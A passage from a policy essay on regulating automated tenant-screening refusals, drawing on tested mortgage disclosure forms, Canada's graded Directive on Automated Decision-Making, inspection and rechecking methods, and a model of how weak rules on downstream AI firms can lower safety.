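| Compare an offer with the final papers | 54.9% | 69.0% |

The new forms did better by similar amounts for experienced and inexperienced borrowers, easy and hard loans, and both kinds of interest rate. CFPB's *A final rule that makes mortgage disclosure better for consumers* reports an overall improvement of 28.8% relative to the old score. The absolute gain was about 17 percentage points.

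The last task is the closest to Ms Dunne's, because people had to notice what had changed between two documents. Even with the new forms, they got almost a third of those answers wrong. They were also answering questions about a sample loan in a supervised session. The National Consumer Law Center later asked whether the new forms encouraged real borrowers to shop around more than the old ones had, which a comprehension test cannot show. The experiment also cannot show how much of the gain came from the rounds of testing and how much from merging two sets of papers.

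Still, this is stronger evidence than most disclosure rules have, and it partly answers the criticism that mandated disclosures fail because people do not understand them. The New York summons experiment is further evidence that a better form can change what people do.

Regulators can also write poor forms, such as the CFPB's checklist for refused credit and Colorado's sample housing notice. The lesson from the mortgage forms is that regulators should test a new form against the one it replaces.

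The CFPB issued the mortgage rule in November 2013, and lenders had to use the forms from 3 October 2015, almost five years after the first interviews. A wrapper company may change its model several times in that period. But a refusal letter for tenants could keep the same headings throughout, because the facts the landlord relied on, their source, the landlord's criterion and the way to dispute them are needed whichever model produced the label.

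### Testing with a pass mark

A useful rule for testing letters would specify the task and the result needed to pass. If the law required only that companies "test" their letters, a company could comply by asking ten colleagues whether the text seemed clear. Under a more specific rule, the tester could give renters a refusal letter wrongly based on another person's eviction case, tell them the applicant's true history, and count how many find the mistake and know how to dispute it.

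Such a test can be small. Suppose 30% of renters find the mistake with the current letter and the company hopes to raise that to 50%. With about 95 people reading each version, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $50 a person, participants would cost $9,500. A wrapper company that uses one template for all its landlords can spread that cost across them, but a landlord who writes his own letters would bear it alone. The regulator should supply the cases and require some participants who read poorly, because a company that chose its own cases and participants could make almost any letter pass.

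*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that agencies use real examples to stress-test the whole process for contesting a decision, both before launch and after any substantial change. Nobody in a pilot should end up worse off than under the old system, and agencies should plan a way to abandon the software if people cannot contest its decisions well enough. These proposals followed a workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates, and are based on argument rather than a trial. For wrappers, retesting is the most important requirement, because the filter that deletes Ms Dunne's link was added after launch.

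### Canada's rising duties

Some wrappers deserve more scrutiny than others, and Canada's federal government scales its requirements to the harm a decision could do. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* took effect in 2019 and covers federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples of such decisions, including those about benefits, entry to the country, government jobs and investigations.

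Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated October 2025, describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total. The system's score as a percentage of that maximum places it in one of four levels, from Level I (up to 25%) to Level IV (above 75%).

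The government amended the Directive in June 2025. Under the earlier text, departments didn't have to give advance notice of Level I decisions, but from Level II upwards they had to give it through every channel they used, including mail and telephone. Software could decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The October 2025 page keeps the four levels, and human involvement and outside expert review still increase with impact.

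Under the earlier text, a department could describe enough safeguards to avoid one of the most important ones, having a human make the final decision. Suppose a benefits system scores 95 of the 169 risk points, or 56%, which makes it Level III. If the department also earns at least 60 of the 75 points for safeguards, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score, leaving about 81 points, or 48%. That lowers the system to Level II, where the earlier text did not require a human to make the final decision.

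Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This counts against them on questions about safeguards, but it lowers the score on questions about risk. A department that rents a wrapper will often not know how the model inside it works, so the tool may underrate the systems that officials understand least. A safer instruction would give unknown risks the highest score until the vendor supplied an answer.

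The Directive does handle secrecy well, by requiring departments that buy proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders do the same, for an audit, investigation or court case. The earlier text also required vendors to deliver every released version to the department. That works for ordinary software, but an AI company that sells access to a model over the internet is unlikely to hand over a copy.

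The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides after launch, and use these records to find and correct problems. Departments would also have to make appeal routes timely, effective and easy to access. These changes would shift assessment from the plan towards the working interface.

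Ashley Casovan, who worked on the Directive, told a parliamentary committee that departments looked for the standard they had to meet but nobody had developed one, according to the record on openparliament.ca. A department required to give a "meaningful explanation" has to decide for itself what that means, which it would not have to do if it were given a tested model letter. The Directive's years of use show that departments can work under graded duties, but not that fewer people receive wrong decisions. It also doesn't apply to private landlords, so rules for Ms Dunne's new case could be modelled on the Directive, but it would not give her a remedy.

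### Steps, rates and inspections

Limits on obstructive design are among the easiest rules to enforce, because an official can open a refusal email, try to dispute the decision and count the steps. Experimental evidence also suggests that such designs influence people. American legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021) that people were more than twice as likely to sign up for a dubious service when the screens used mild tricks, and almost four times as likely when they used aggressive ones. Disputing a refusal is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

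A ban on "unnecessary" steps would lead to arguments about which steps are necessary. A regulator could instead require that disputing a refusal take no more steps or documents than applying did. Ms Dunne applied without a notary, so under this rule the landlord could not require one for her dispute. The company could still obey the rule and leave disputes unanswered for months, so the rule also needs a deadline for answering them.

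Published rates would show some of that delay, but they can mislead when few people appeal, as the insurers' figures did. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the number and nature of challenges because a high rate may indicate a flaw. But a high rate may also mean that the letter clearly explains how to appeal, so a regulator that punished high rates would give companies a reason to hide the appeal route.

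Companies should therefore also publish the results of random rechecks. If independent staff rechecked 400 refusals and found 10% wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between 7% and 13%. At half an hour each, the rechecks would take 200 hours, which is too much for a small landlord but feasible for a vendor that serves hundreds of them.

Inspection finds faults that appear only in the live product, but it works badly when a company knows who the inspector is. Newspapers reported in 2017 that Uber had used a program called Greyball to show some officials a version of its app with cars that did not exist. Inspectors should therefore pose as ordinary applicants, as American housing agencies have done for decades by sending matched pairs of testers to landlords. They should then compare what they see with the company's logs.

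In *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association proposed asking whether most outcomes would stay the same without the software's output. It wanted Colorado to treat unchanged outcomes as a sign that the software had little influence. An inspector could use this approach to test whether the label matters by giving letting agents 200 old files without labels. If they accepted half the applicants whom agents had previously declined, the landlord could hardly maintain that his staff decided independently.

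### When only the wrapper company has duties

All five rules so far fall mainly on the wrapper company, the landlord or the regulator. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, argue that leaving the model developer out can make a product less safe than having no rule. Their model has an AI company that first brings a technology to safety level *β₀*, and a specialist firm that then raises it to *β₁*. In the simplest version, their profits are:

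$$U_G=\delta r\beta_1-c_0\beta_0^2\qquad U_D=(1-\delta)r\beta_1-c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

Here *G* is the AI company and *D* is the specialist. Revenue rises with safety at a rate *r*, and the AI company gets a share *δ* of it. The constants *c₀* and *c₁* set the cost of safety work, which rises faster the more of it a firm does. In the paper, the firms bargain over *δ* in advance. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose they split revenue equally, with *r* = 4 and both cost constants equal to 1.

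| Rule | AI company's safety work | Wrapper company's addition | Final safety | AI company's profit | Wrapper company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Wrapper must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.60 | 0.36 |
| AI company must reach 1.2 and wrapper 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Without a rule, each firm does one unit of safety work. If the law requires a final level of 1.8, the AI company can do nothing and leave the wrapper company to meet the requirement by itself. The wrapper company complies because it still earns slightly more than it would by leaving the market, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule. If the law instead sets a suitable minimum for each firm, safety and both firms' profits rise. Neither firm would do the extra work alone, because it would bear the whole cost and share the revenue.

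The rule backfires only if it is weak, meaning that its minimum is no higher than the level the firms would have reached anyway. A strict minimum of 2.4 for the wrapper company alone would also produce a safety level of 2.4 in this example, but it would eliminate that company's profit. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, by one of the researchers, compares weak downstream rules to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. The article stresses that the model does not measure any existing law.

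The argument that duties on wrapper companies might let AI companies do less applies to only some of the tenant tool's faults. Either company could prevent the model from confusing dismissed eviction cases with proven ones, so the AI company might do less if the wrapper company had a duty to prevent it. But no AI company could have fixed the preselected button, so a rule about the button would not lead it to do less. A firm that sells the same model for thousands of purposes would also hardly change its safety budget because of a rule on tenant screening. It would be more likely to cut back if lawmakers in every sector put all the duties on wrapper companies.

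*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, also favours starting with the companies that develop models. It studies downstream firms, which modify another company's model. There are many such firms. Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Regulating downstream firms directly would burden small companies most and be hard to enforce, and these firms may lack the access they need to find the risks they have created. But model developers cannot foresee every modification. The paper recommends voluntary guidance for both groups, regulation of model developers that covers modification risks, and targeted duties for downstream firms only where they can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

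Williams and colleagues focus mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they leave out firms that use a model without modifying it. The model developer controls much of what matters for those dangers. For a refused tenant, the decisive choices are in the court search, the email and the agent's screen, which the model developer never sees. Their reasoning therefore supports direct duties on the tenant-screening company and a duty on the model developer to share information.

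That upstream duty can be modest. The AI company could give notice before replacing or retiring a model, document known weaknesses, and let customers store the exact answers they receive. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* describe duties for "Midstream Developers", companies in the middle of the supply chain, and would require the parties to share relevant documentation of this kind.

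### Objections from both sides

Business groups have a strong point about cost. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complained that Colorado had not estimated publicly what its rules would cost companies, and asked for an estimate before the state settled the rules' scope and timetable. If the state would not give companies a year, the Chamber wanted it to phase in the duties, starting with the most important. Regulators can estimate such costs. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanied the British regulator's draft guidance on automated decisions, included the cost to organisations of reading the guidance.

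The Chamber also wants to keep scores themselves secret, because people could use them to work out how a model operates. One applicant who learns that her label was "decline" can work out very little. A service that collected thousands of precise scores could learn more, so the objection is stronger for numerical scores and repeated requests than for Ms Dunne's label.

CCIA warns that if changes to work shifts triggered notices and rights to human review, companies would focus on trivial cases and people with serious ones would wait longer. That is a good reason to limit the duties to decisions such as refusing someone a home or a job. The group also wants a general ban on high-stakes uses to protect the developer that issues it, without any duty to monitor customers. Developers can hardly monitor their customers, but an unchecked ban should not also excuse them from telling known customers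 when they replace a model.

Consumer groups think Colorado's draft rules contain loopholes. EPIC, a privacy organisation, submitted joint comments in October 2026 with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The three groups called the rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams testified at the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The tenant tool's faults illustrate this concern, because a company could send a notice on time, offer human review and still leave the applicant with the words "rental history" and a dead link.

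These two positions conflict less than they seem to. A standard letter with a blank for the decisive fact would cost a small landlord less than working out what a duty to be "meaningful" requires, and it would be harder to evade. CCIA itself recommends the notices that American lenders already send as proven models. The main disagreement is over how specific the fact in the blank must be.

xAI's suit raises the question of whether a state may impose such rules at all. Since Colorado has dropped the duty of care, a renewed challenge would have to concentrate on what is left, mainly disclosure, human review and the developers' documents. If it relied on freedom of speech, the state could cite *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services, unless the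 requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome. A letter that names an eviction case and the court it came from would probably meet that test. A duty to describe a product's "known harmful uses" is easier to attack, because a company can dispute what counts as harmful. This gives regulators a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to prescribe facts about the applicant's case.

### The six rules on one refusal

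| Fault | Prescribed notice | Test before launch | Design limits | Published rates | Live inspection | Developer duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another woman's eviction | Yes, if it prints the case | No | No | Rarely | Only by rechecking files | No |
| "Rental history" as the reason | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Account and notarised ID | No | Yes | Yes | Hint: few disputes | Yes | No |
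| "Decline" already selected | No | Only if agents take part | No | Hint: few overrides | Yes | No |
| Replaced model | Only for people with a dismissed case | No | No | Hint: more reversals | Yes, if logs record versions | Yes |
| Deleted link | No, but a printed phone number helps | No, the filter came later | Perhaps | Hint: disputes fall in March | Yes | No |

Inspection finds the most faults, but it would reach few products. Colorado's legislature budgeted two-fifths of a position for enforcement. If an inspection took a week, that official could complete about 18 a year, and with 360 products on the market, inspecting them all would take 20 years. Published dispute and override rates could help the official decide which vendors to visit first. Good reasons to visit a vendor early include disputes that suddenly fall to zero and agents who never override a label.

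The prescribed notice is the only rule that gives Ms Dunne a good chance of finding the other woman's eviction. It works without an inspector and has better experimental support than most of the other rules. A regulator with little money should therefore start with a tested letter that shows the decisive record and a phone number, then limit the number of steps needed to dispute it. Requiring the AI company to announce when it replaces a model costs little more. Compulsory rates and inspections require staff, so the state could apply them first to the vendors that screen the most people for the most serious decisions.

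None of the six rules would help an applicant whose eviction was real but happened nine years ago, after she lost a job. Her letter would be accurate, the dispute button would work, and an attentive agent could still refuse her because the landlord's policy is to reject anyone who has ever been evicted. Housing law determines whether landlords may have such a policy.
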